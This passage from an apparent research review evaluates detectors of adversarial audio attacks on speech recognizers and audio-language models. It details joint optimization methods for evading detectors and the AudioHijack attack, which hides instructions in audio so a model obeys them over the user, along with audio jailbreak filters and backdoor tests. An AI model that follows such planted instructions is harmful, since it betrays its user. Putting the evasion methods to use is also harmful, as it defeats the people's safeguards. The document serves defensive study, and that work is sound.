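On the Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 recognizer, the attacker had to raise the noise by only 0.3 dB to evade the Gaussian classifier. On the German one, the increase was 3 dB, rather than the 33 dB in the main table. The paper reports filter results only for the noisier attacks, so it is unknown whether the filter would catch these quieter ones. A vote among several Gaussian classifiers or the neural network might also catch some of them.

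Other versions of the attack supported the paper's conclusion. When the loudness limit began to fall immediately, the perturbations stayed faint but the AUROC remained between 0.85 and 1. Penalties that compared the attacked and clean distributions step by step mostly did not affect detection, although one lowered the AUROC on the Mandarin transformer to 0.76. But a defender can't rely on the attacker choosing a version that fails. The evidence for DistriBlock is strongest on the English transformer, where none of the quieter attacks brought the AUROC below 0.76.

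These figures are also only upper limits on how loud a perturbation must be to evade detection. Each attack ran for 1,000 steps with a few hand-picked settings, and a longer search could probably find quieter perturbations.

### Newer recognizers and other uses of entropy

DistriBlock's mean entropy also worked on Whisper in the 2026 study of number formats, so the signal isn't limited to the recognizers in the original tests. The two studies share a first author, so this is not an independent replication.

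*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) gives a further reason to doubt that evasion has to be noisy. Its method, AudioShield, protects speakers' privacy from recognizers. It alters a compressed representation of the speech inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and reconstructs it, rather than perturbing the waveform directly. The result is then turned back into audio. The spectral features of this audio had nearly the same distribution as those of the originals, while those of examples from other methods clearly diverged. A noise filter may therefore have little to remove from AudioShield's output. But the comparison covers the sound and not the recognizer's output probabilities, so it doesn't show that AudioShield would get past DistriBlock.

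Some defenses against backdoor attacks also measure entropy, but treat low entropy as the warning sign. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a model's training so that a hidden trigger in the audio later produces an output of their choice. *SpeechGuard* (2026) adds strong disturbances to many copies of a recording and measures the entropy of the predictions. Predictions for clean speech change a lot, but a trigger keeps them close to the attacker's chosen output. *SpeechGuard* therefore flags recordings with low entropy, which a rule that looks only for high entropy would miss.

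*GhostWord* (2026) describes a backdoor that this kind of test failed to find. The paper adapted the test to single words by disturbing the audio 1,000 times and computing the entropy of the words the recognizer output at a given position. In a small set of poisoned recordings, the average entropy was almost the same for the words the attacker controlled as for the others.

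## Networks trained to tell attacked audio from clean audio

DistriBlock uses hand-picked measures that were expected to reveal an attack. A trained classifier is a separate network that instead learns what to look for from examples of attacked and clean recordings. Such a network can work from the audio alone, without a second recognizer or access to the first one's probabilities. But it learns from particular attacks, and an attacker may use a different one.

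### A small network and two sets of attacks

In *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (2019), Samizade, Tan and colleagues trained a convolutional network to label each recording as clean or attacked. It remains a standard example of this approach. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of safety in embodied AI lists no other defense for speech recognizers that trains a classifier on the audio.

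The detector first reduces each frame to 40 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, computed with a mel filter, a logarithm and a cosine transform. The network processes the resulting grid like an image. Three convolutional layers slide 2-by-2 filters over the grid, because small filters should pick up small perturbations. A layer of 128 units then combines the results, and the network outputs a probability for each of the two labels. The network needs inputs of a fixed size, so Samizade and colleagues padded every recording with zeros to 698 frames, the length of their longest one.

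They built two datasets:

| | White-box set | Black-box set |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Carlini and Wagner's gradient method | Genetic algorithm |
| Attacked model | DeepSpeech | Keyword spotter, which picks one word from a short list |
| Host audio | Common Voice sentences, 1 to 7 seconds | Single spoken commands, about 1 second |
| Attacked clips | 900 | 1,800 |
| Clean clips | 900 | 1,800 |

The white-box set comes from 100 recordings in each of three length classes, with every recording attacked using three target texts: "open all doors", "switch off wifi connection" and a 14-word sentence about a restaurant reservation. The black-box set comes from 20 clips of each of ten commands, with every clip turned into each of the other nine commands.

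The network trained on 75% of the clips, and the rest served for testing. No host recording appeared in both parts. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Trained on | Tested on white-box attacks | Tested on black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attacks | 99.31% | 82.07% |
| Black-box attacks | 48.76% | 98.42% |
| Both | 95.53% | 96.41% |

On the attack type it had trained on, the network was about as accurate as MVP-EARS. An accuracy of 99.31% on 450 test clips means about three errors per run. The paper doesn't report how many were false alarms. If the error rate were the same for clean and attacked clips, the service with a million recordings would get about 7,000 false alarms.

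Accuracy dropped sharply on the attack type not used in training, to as low as 48.76%, which is no better than guessing. Training on both types recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the error rate on white-box attacks was 4.47%, compared with 0.69% after training on white-box attacks alone.

Samizade and colleagues also trained the network on white-box attacks with two of the three target sentences and tested it on attacks with the third. Accuracy was between 99.26% and 99.82%, so the network doesn't seem to depend on the target text or its length. This test is much easier than one with a new attack method, because the algorithm, the recognizer and the speech collection stayed the same. They also made attacks with all three targets from each host recording, and they don't say whether the same recordings appeared in both training and testing for this experiment.

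### What the network probably learned

*The defender's perspective on automatic speaker verification* (2023), an overview of defenses for systems that check a speaker's identity, states the general objection to such detectors. It calls them attack-dependent because they look for cues to specific kinds of adversarial example and can miss attacks made with other algorithms.

Samizade and colleagues' results fit this objection. Their network detected the white-box perturbations more accurately than the black-box ones, even though the white-box perturbations were fainter. The researchers' explanation is that the gradient method used for the white-box attacks leaves small but distinctive patterns, while the genetic algorithm used for the black-box attacks produces noise more like ordinary background noise. The network may therefore have learned to recognize the patterns of one algorithm rather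 than a property that all attacks share.

But besides the algorithm, the two datasets also differ in their speech collections, attacked models and recording lengths. Length could matter a great deal because of the padding. A one-second command fills only about 100 of the 698 frames, and the rest are zeros. When a network trained on commands receives a six-second sentence, most of the speech falls in frames that held only zeros during training. This could bring the accuracy down to chance even if both attacks left the same traces. A network trained on sentences doesn't have this problem with short commands, which would also explain why the transfer worked better in that direction.

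Isolating the effect of the algorithm would require running both attacks on the same recordings and against the same model. Researchers have done this for speaker verification, where the system decides whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker.

### Changing only the attack

In *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a similar convolutional network on two attacks against the same verification system, with the same split of speakers. The basic iterative method changes all the speech features slightly in each of five steps, while the saliency method changes one feature value at a time for 300 steps.

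The study reports accuracy and the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses attacks as often as it flags clean recordings. Random guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Iterative | 99.83% | 0.18% |
| Saliency | Saliency | 99.44% | 0.46% |
| Iterative | Saliency | 48.61% | 50.55% |
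| Saliency | Iterative | 57.73% | 10.15% |
| Both | Iterative | 99.48% | 0.46% |
| Both | Saliency | 99.09% | 0.92% |

Changing only the attack algorithm can therefore make a trained detector useless. As in Samizade and colleagues' test, the failure is lopsided, but differences between speech collections can't explain it here. Training on both attacks barely reduced accuracy in this test.

The fourth row also shows that accuracy can understate how well a detector separates attacks from clean recordings. The equal error rate of 10.15% means that the detector still gave most attacks higher scores than clean recordings. Its accuracy was only 57.73% because its threshold was wrong for the new attack. Samizade and colleagues report only accuracy, so their network may also have ranked unfamiliar attacks better than the table suggests. An operator could choose the threshold from clean recordings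 alone, but catching about 90% of the unfamiliar attacks in the fourth row would mean flagging about 10% of clean recordings.

The strength of the training attacks also affected detection. Networks trained on the faintest perturbations detected stronger ones with at least 99.8% accuracy. Networks trained on the strongest perturbations were 48.61% accurate on the faintest, probably because they labeled everything as clean. These results favor training on faint attacks. Switching to a different verification system hurt detection less, with an equal error rate of at most 6.27%.

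Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, report more encouraging results. Their detector first uses a denoising network to estimate what the clean recording sounded like. It subtracts this estimate from the audio and classifies what is left, which should be mostly perturbation. They trained it on attacks against four speaker identification systems, each time leaving out one of four attack methods, and then tested it on clean recordings and the missing attack:

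| Attack left out of training | AUROC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (a single gradient step) | 0.983 | 4.46% |
| Projected gradient descent, limit on the largest change | 0.980 | 5.12% |
| Projected gradient descent, limit on total energy | 0.956 | 9.50% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.916 | 14.68% |

When trained on all four attacks, the detector had an AUROC of 0.961 on the whole test set, so it generalized. But the first three attacks are similar, and leaving one out still left two like it in the training data. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses a different optimization, was the hardest to detect when left out. Its AUROC was 0.045 lower than with all four attacks in training, although the abstract reports a drop of no more than 0.03 for unknown attacks. The denoising network came from an earlier study, and the paper doesn't say whether that network had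 been trained on the attack left out of the classifier's training.

### From speaker systems to speech recognizers

Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether one detector could work for all audio systems. They trained a network to name the algorithm behind an attack on a speaker identification system, with "clean" as one of the possible answers. The network was right 90.2% of the time and recognized 98.8% of clean recordings.

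They then tested it on attacks against a transformer speech recognizer. Accuracy fell to 5%, and the network labeled about half of the attacked files as clean. The speech also changed from online videos of celebrities to audiobooks, so the new type of recognizer may not be the only cause.

Villalba and colleagues tried to adapt the detector by fitting a new classifier to the network's internal representation, using 100 samples from the speech recognizer test. This raised accuracy to 50%, but the adapted detector recognized only 31.2% of clean recordings as clean and flagged the rest as attacks. It also missed between 9% and 33% of attacks, depending on the algorithm.

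A second network, trained to estimate the signal-to-noise ratio of the perturbation instead of naming the algorithm, did better. On the speech recognizer data, it correctly labeled 82% of clean recordings without any adaptation. For perturbations between 0 and 40 dB, more than 88% of its estimates were within 10 dB of the true value. Estimating the strength of the noise therefore seems to transfer between systems better than identifying the algorithm. It is less reliable for faint attacks, however, and the network labeled 30% of attacks at 50 dB and 76% of those at 60 dB as clean. Its false positive rate of 18% on audiobooks is also far too high for any service, and background noise from streets or kitchens would probably raise it.

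### Scanning a recognizer's activations

A detector can avoid depending on known attacks by learning only what clean speech looks like. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, apply this idea to the recognizer's internal activations, the values its units compute while processing the audio. They expect an attack to push some of these activations unusually high. Because nobody knows in advance which ones will be affected, the detector searches for the most suspicious group.

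1. Run a set of clean recordings through the recognizer and store the activations of one layer. Each unit at each time step counts as a separate node.
2. Run the new recording through the recognizer. For each node, compute the share of clean recordings with an activation at least as high. This is the node's p-value, and a small one means that the activation is unusually high.
3. Sort the nodes by p-value and score every group that consists of the *k* smallest.
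4. Use the highest of these scores as the suspicion score of the recording.

The score is the Berk-Jones statistic:

$$\phi(\alpha, N_\alpha, N) = N\left[x \ln\frac{x}{\alpha} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-\alpha}\right], \quad x = \frac{N_\alpha}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of nodes in the group and $N_\alpha$ is the number with a p-value up to α. In clean speech, about 5% of all nodes should have a p-value below 0.05, and the statistic measures how far the observed share *x* departs from this expectation. In the search, α is the largest p-value in the group, so $N_\alpha$ includes every node in the group and *x* = 1. The score of the *k* smallest p-values then simplifies to *k* ln(1/α).

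Suppose a layer has only six nodes, and an attacked recording gives p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.80. The smallest alone scores ln(100) = 4.6. The four smallest together score 4 × ln(20) = 12.0, which is the maximum, because adding the fifth reduces the score to 4.6 and the search excludes p-values above 0.5. A clean recording with p-values of 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.95 scores at most 2.8.

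The layers had up to 541,440 nodes, so checking every possible group of them would be impossible. For this kind of statistic, the best group always consists of the nodes with the smallest p-values, so the detector can sort the nodes by p-value and check at most one group for each node.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the method on DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's attack, using 800 clean recordings as the reference, 200 others for testing and 90 attacks. They also tested it on Lingvo, a recognizer with an encoder and a decoder, with a psychoacoustic attack, 300 reference recordings, 100 clean test recordings and 100 attacks. They scanned four layers in each recognizer and report the AUROC for each layer:

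| Layer | DeepSpeech, Common Voice | DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech | Lingvo, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.568 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.571 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.527 | 0.479 |

The best layer of DeepSpeech did better than temporal dependency, which reached 0.936 and 0.930. But the results depend heavily on the layer. One layer's AUROC of 0.038 means that attacked recordings almost always scored as less suspicious than clean ones. The search detects only unusually high activations, and the attack probably lowered them in this layer. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.962.

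An operator needs examples of attacks to choose which layer to scan and whether to reverse the score, so the method still depends on known attacks, though much less than a classifier trained on them. Layer 3 was the best on both speech collections, which helps, but both tests used the same attack on the same recognizer. On Lingvo, where both the recognizer and the attack were different, the best layer reached only 0.755, and it isn't clear which change caused the drop.

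The detector also compares the same number of time steps for every recording, so Akinwande and colleagues cut each recording to the length of the shortest. They found that the choice of segment made no significant difference, because both attacks perturb the whole recording. An attack that changes only the last word of a long sentence could fall outside the segment scanned.

### Clues that carry over to new attacks

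The objection about unseen attacks is much weaker for detectors that examine how an attack changes the recognizer's output, such as DistriBlock and the MVP-EARS detector of Zeng and colleagues. Both detected kinds of targeted attack they had not trained on, though DistriBlock's network did worse on untargeted attacks. Neither detector depends on the noise in the audio, which can differ from one attack algorithm to the next.

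An attacker can optimize against a trained classifier as well as the recognizer, and none of the tests on new algorithms covers this.

### Trained detectors for audio-language models

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* trained a detector on the internal signals of an audio-language model, which can follow spoken instructions as well as transcribe them. The detector measures how much attention each token of the model's answer gives to the audio and how much it gives to the user's instructions. A linear SVM then uses the difference to classify the recording as clean or attacked. The detector caught 93% of ordinary attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The adaptive attack mentioned earlier cut these figures to 69% and 90%. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings, the false positive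 rate rose from about 2% to about 8%. All these attacks came from one method, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would handle others.

Other trained detectors look for harmful requests instead of perturbations. They defend against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, tested VoiceShield, a classifier built on Whisper, as a filter in front of ten open models:

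| Attack | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking a jailbreak prompt directly | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Wrapping the request in a story | 37.6% | 16.2% |
| Hiding the request among harmless content | 16.5% | 15.2% |
| Trying many voices, accents and languages | 45.8% | 44.1% |
| Trying many changes to the sound, such as echo or pitch | 22.3% | 18.9% |

The filter stopped almost all the direct requests but made little difference when the attacker tried many ways of saying the same thing. It also raised the share of harmless requests that went unanswered from 17.1% to 30.7%.

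Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AEGIS* that audio-language models often represent a request as harmful in their middle layers but answer it anyway. Their defense adds a small network that uses one of these layers to estimate the risk. If the estimate is high, the defense switches on extra weights in later layers that make the model more likely to refuse.

Liao and colleagues tested whether the defense generalizes by training on two collections of jailbreaks and testing on a third. Averaged over six models, the share of unsafe answers was 17.9% without the defense, 2.6% when training excluded the tested collection and 0.4% when training included it. This is good evidence of generalization, but the results varied between models. On Mistral's Voxtral Small, unsafe answers on one collection fell from 22.8% to only 13.2% when training excluded it, compared with 0.6% when training included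 it. The defense also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by about seven percentage points on average. They did not test attacks designed to evade the defense.

We can learn little from these results about detecting attacks on speech recognizers. AEGIS learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but an attacker's command can be harmless as text. "Unlock the door" is dangerous only because the owner of the house never said it, so a detector that classifies requests by their content has no basis for flagging it.

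## Attacks that optimize against the recognizer and the detector together

A joint attack has two goals: the recognizer must output the target text, and the detector must rate the recording as clean. One objective can combine them, with a single limit on loudness:

$$\min_\delta \; \ell\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,t\bigr) + \lambda\, D(x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

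Here ℓ is the loss on the target text, for instance the CTC loss. The detector loss *D* is small when the detector rates the recording as clean, and λ sets how much weight it gets. Only *D* depends on the kind of detector:

| Detector | Detector loss |
|---|---|
| Trained classifier | $-\log p_{\text{clean}}(x+\delta)$ |
| Uncertainty score *s*, averaged over random draws *r* | $\mathbb{E}_r\left[s(f_r(x+\delta))\right]$ |
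| Auxiliary recognizers $f_1, f_2, \dots$ | $\sum_j \ell\bigl(f_j(x+\delta),\,t\bigr)$ |

In the first row, $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label "clean". In the last row, every auxiliary recognizer has the same target text as the target recognizer. *WaveGuard*, which compares the transcripts of a recording and an altered copy, describes an adaptive attack of this form. The attack's objective has one loss for the recording and one for the altered copy, both with the same target text.

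Comparing only finished transcripts, as Zeng and colleagues do in MVP-EARS, doesn't block this attack. The similarity score has no useful gradient, but the attacker can use the gradients of each recognizer's own loss instead. If all the recognizers output the target text, their transcripts get the highest score on any similarity measure.

Secret weights are a bigger obstacle. An attacker can't compute gradients for a commercial service and has to rely on queries or transfer.

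### Weak transfer and joint attacks

Weak transfer protects a disagreement detector against an attacker who can't model the auxiliary recognizers. A perturbation that fools several recognizers at once may still exist, because a transfer test only checks how a perturbation built for one recognizer affects another and doesn't search for one that works on both.

The early attacks on two recognizers in sequence are weak evidence for the second claim. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj later minimized the summed loss of two pretrained recognizers, and both recognizers output most of the target text.

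A rough calculation suggests that an attack need not be much louder to fool additional recognizers. Suppose one perturbation fools the first recognizer without affecting the second, another does the reverse, and the two are equally strong but have uncorrelated waveforms. Their sum is 3 dB louder than either one. For four recognizers, the increase would be 6 dB. Real perturbations interfere with each other, as the sequential attacks showed, so the actual increase could be much larger, but a joint attack can correct for the interference at every step.

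Joint attacks that succeed against two pretrained recognizers as similar as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT may not succeed against less similar pairs. A joint attack is at least as hard as an attack on the most resistant recognizer alone, so a recurrent encoder-decoder used as the auxiliary recognizer could still be hard to fool.

An operator who can keep the auxiliary recognizer secret therefore needs one to which attacks rarely transfer. If attackers know which recognizer it is, it has to be hard to attack directly. A recognizer can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. For example, DeepSpeech 0.1.1 caught nearly all fixed attacks on version 0.1.0, but nothing suggests that it is harder to attack.

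### Ten image detectors

The best-known tests of joint attacks come from image recognition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. Four of the ten are especially relevant to audio because they resemble the trained classifiers and dropout detectors used for speech.

The first detector adds an "adversarial" class to the image classifier itself. The second is a separate network that sees the image, and the third is a network that reads one of the classifier's inner layers. The fourth measures how much the output varies under dropout. Distortion is the Euclidean distance between the original image and the attacked one, and the last column converts its increase to decibels for comparison with audio:

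| Detector | Images | Ordinary attacks caught | Distortion, ordinary attack | Distortion, joint attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional class | Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 | 0.8 dB |
| Separate network | Handwritten digits | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.0 dB |
| Network on an inner layer | Color photographs | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 | 2.6 dB |
| Dropout | Handwritten digits | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 | 5.1 dB |
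| Dropout | Color photographs | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 14 dB |

The joint attacks succeeded every time against the first two detectors and 98% of the time against the dropout detector. The changes to the color photographs were invisible in every case, but the attack on the dropout detector made almost noticeable changes to the digits.

Detectors that used a second network were the easiest to evade. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising, since a perturbation that can fool one network can presumably fool two. Their results also show that a high detection rate on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch adaptive ones. The second network caught 98% of fixed attacks on the digits, but evading it took only about 13% more distortion.

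The inner-layer detector caught 99% of attacks made with simple methods, but it did worse on Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, even when that attack was not adapted to evade it. The best version they could train caught 81% of these attacks and also flagged 28% of clean images.

Dropout held up best, and it looked even better at first because Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack failed. That attack's objective included the detector's uncertainty score. They found that the probabilities used to compute the score can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no fixed weight kept the goals of producing the target label and evading the detector in balance. The successful attack could leave the score out because uncertainty is low whenever all the random versions of the network give the target label.

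Another of the ten defenses blurred the image before classifying it. Blurring removed the effect of 80% of ordinary low-confidence attacks, but it is mathematically equivalent to adding a layer to the network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with this layer included, the average distortion did not increase. The same probably applies to the low-pass filter that Pizarro and colleagues use alongside DistriBlock.

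### Keeping the detector secret

Carlini and Wagner also found that keeping a detector's weights secret gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew the type of detector. They split the training data in half, trained one copy of the defended network on each half, and attacked one copy using only the other. For the classifier with the additional class, 98% of the attacks transferred, and the average distortion was just 4% higher than in the same test without a defense. Attacks on the dropout detector transferred 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion.

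In speech, whether keeping a detector secret helps probably depends on the type of detector. Targeted attacks rarely transfer between recognizers that lack self-supervised pretraining, so keeping an auxiliary recognizer of this kind secret should help. A trained classifier, however, gives the whole recording a single label, and almost every attack on the small digit recognizer transferred once that recognizer also gave a single label per recording. An attacker could therefore train a substitute for a secret audio classifier and have a good chance of fooling the original, though I infer this from results on a very small recognizer.

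Dropout could also benefit from weak transfer. Carlini and Wagner found that evading dropout on images was nearly as hard as building an attack that transfers to another model. They suggested that randomization might work as a defense if someone could prevent transfer altogether. Attacks transfer less between speech recognizers than between image classifiers. But the random versions of one recognizer share their weights, and the attacks in *Watch What You Pretrain For* worked on wav2vec 2.0 with dropout left on. Dropout is therefore unlikely to protect as well as a separate recognizer would.

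### When the two goals conflict

An attack that minimizes the sum of two losses can fail even when a suitable perturbation exists. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) identify two reasons in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*.

The first problem is that the attack may keep improving on a goal it has already met. For example, it may make the input look far cleaner than the detector requires while the classifier still gives the correct label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its limited distortion on something it no longer needs. A different λ may help, but the best value isn't known in advance and can change during the search.

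The second reason is that the gradients of the two losses can point in nearly opposite directions, so progress on one goal undoes progress on the other. Suppose the input has only two numbers, the gradient of the recognizer's loss is (1, 0) and that of the detector's loss is (−0.8, 0.6). A small step against the first gradient lowers the recognizer's loss but raises the detector's loss by 80% as much. The conflict disappears if the attack removes the part of the first gradient that lies along the second:

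$$(1,\,0) + 0.8 \times (-0.8,\,0.6) = (0.36,\,0.48)$$

This direction is perpendicular to the detector's gradient, so a small step against it leaves the detector's loss unchanged. The step still lowers the recognizer's loss, but only 36% as much as before.

Bryniarski and colleagues tried two remedies. The selective attack works on only one goal at a time and turns to the detector once the classifier gives the target label. The orthogonal attack also removes the conflicting part of each gradient. They tested the attacks on four image detectors that nobody had broken before. The table shows how often a targeted attack succeeded without being flagged, with the detector set to a 5% false positive rate and each pixel value changed by at most 1% of its range:

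| Detector | Best attack in the original paper | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses that attacks tend to exploit | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Network that reads the classifier's activations | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Comparison with a second, transformed classifier | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Statistics of neighboring pixels | 3% | not tested | 99% |

When the limit rose to about 3% of the range, a common choice in image research, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. At the smaller limit, the orthogonal attack did much worse than the selective one on the activation detector, so removing the conflict doesn't always help. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against using their method without first understanding the defense.

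The fourth detector is relevant to the argument about discrete transcripts because it relies on rounding, which has no useful gradient. It rounds the differences between neighboring pixels to whole numbers and counts them. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counts with a smooth approximation and used its gradients, so the rounding made the attack harder to set up but didn't prevent it. They had rebuilt the detector with a small network in place of the original classifier, so the result applies to the pixel statistics and not to the exact published system.

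Perturbation waste may also explain part of the loud noise in the main attack on DistriBlock. The attack's penalty keeps pulling each score toward the clean average even after the detector would accept the recording. An attack whose penalty stopped at the detector's threshold might need less noise. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used a similar cutoff against a detector that estimates how typical an image's internal features are. Their penalty fell to zero once the image looked more typical than half of the training data.

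Developers can also use joint attacks to improve a detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains an image detector on examples optimized to evade it, in a game where the attacker changes the image and the defender changes the detector's weights. This training covers only the attacks that the developer's own search finds, so developers still need to test the trained detector with an independent attack.

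### Joint attacks on audio detectors

Researchers have run joint or closely related attacks on several detectors that measure uncertainty, and the defenses that held up best faced the weakest attacks. The attack on the dropout detector used a lower dropout rate than the detector did, and the attack on the Bayesian layer had no access to gradients. Attackers with full access reduced detection to about chance for the three-format defense and for DistriBlock's single-Gaussian and neural-network detectors, although the noise they added to fool DistriBlock was often loud enough for a filter to catch.

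Pizarro and colleagues also report that in 2020 another group evaded the temporal dependency detector with an attack that preserved what the detector checks, the consistency between parts of the recording.

The evidence on disagreement detectors is indirect. Zeng and colleagues only simulated the similarity scores of attacks that fool several recognizers, and the attack on two pretrained recognizers did not include a detector. ZQ-Attack got commands past MVP-EARS, but it relied on transfer. None of these tests measured how loud a perturbation has to be to fool MVP-EARS when the attacker can optimize against all of its recognizers. That experiment would be straightforward with open recognizers and would reveal more about the detector than another test on fixed attacks.

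There is also little evidence for networks that classify the audio itself. Samizade and colleagues tested theirs on fixed attacks, and the DistriBlock network takes only the recognizer's output probabilities as input. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that a network working directly on the audio would be easy to evade, because the equivalent design was the weakest for images. The classifier would add only one more number for the attack to control. The perturbation also has to control a whole transcript rather than one label, which might make audio harder to attack than images, but that difficulty exists even without a detector.

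### Attention in audio-language models

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (April 2026) describes AudioHijack, an attack that hides an instruction in a recording so that an audio-language model follows it instead of the user's request. The attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average across 13 models, depending on the type of misbehavior. The attack's objective includes a term that steers the model's attention toward the audio and away from the user's instructions.

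This steering leaves the trace that the linear attention detector checks for. When the researchers weakened the trace, the detector's precision (the share of flagged recordings that are attacks) fell to 0.90 and its recall (the share of attacks caught) to 0.69.

This attack was only mildly adaptive, because the attacker reduced a signal the detector relies on but did not optimize against the detector's score. A white-box attacker could probably include the score in the objective, since the classifier is linear and the attention values come from the model itself. The reported 0.69 is therefore better read as an upper estimate of recall against an informed attacker.

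The attack also doesn't depend much on the steering term, which raised the success rate by only 0.01 to 0.14 when the researchers trained the attack on many different user requests. However, the model's attention to the attacked audio increased during optimization even without the term. Some of the signal may therefore result from taking control of the model, in which case the attacker's goals of controlling the model and evading detection would conflict. A full joint attack would show how much of the signal an attacker can remove before the hidden instruction stops working.

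### Whether robust detection is easier than robust recognition

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that for classifiers, detecting attacks has only a limited advantage over classifying the attacked inputs correctly. A detector that is robust up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust up to ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. This matters because researchers often choose detection as a seemingly easier alternative to making a model give the right answer under attack, which has proved very difficult.

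A system is robust here if it accepts the clean input and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of it. The new classifier receives an input that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier copies the system's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within another ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and copies the system's label for that input. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within that range. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the label must be correct.

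Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust up to ε.

The theorem helps check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published image detectors and found that the results of 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best existing one had 30%. The attacks used to test these detectors were probably too weak, since most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks and an unnoticed breakthrough is less likely.

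Tramèr's proof concerns classifiers with a fixed set of labels, but the argument also works for transcription if we change what counts as a correct answer. Requiring an exact transcript would be too strict, since the English transformer in the DistriBlock study made at least one mistake in 20% of clean recordings. We can instead define a set of acceptable transcripts for each recording, such as all those that don't contain a dangerous command the speaker never said. If the detector lets through only acceptable transcripts within ε, the search again finds one. A detector that reliably blocks targeted attacks can therefore be turned into a slow recognizer that resists targeted attacks of half the amplitude.

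Halving a perturbation's amplitude raises the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB, so a detector that stopped every targeted attack at 24 dB or higher would imply a recognizer that resists every such attack at 30 dB or higher. Ordinary recognizers are far from that robust, since attacks on wav2vec 2.0 succeeded every time at 32 to 35 dB. A claim that a detector stops every such attack would need much better evidence than a high AUROC on fixed attacks.

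The argument applies to audio only if changes are measured with a true distance metric, under which two successive changes never move a recording farther than the sum of their sizes. Euclidean distance between waveforms meets this requirement, but a psychoacoustic threshold doesn't, because it depends on the host audio. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that play an additional sound before the speech, since that isn't a small change to the recording.

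The comparison is also less informative for audio than for images, where years of work on robust classifiers show what is currently achievable. The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training, which includes attacked examples in the training data. Pizarro and colleagues consider it computationally demanding and of limited use on large speech collections. Without a strong baseline for robust transcription, it is harder to tell when a detector's results are implausibly good.
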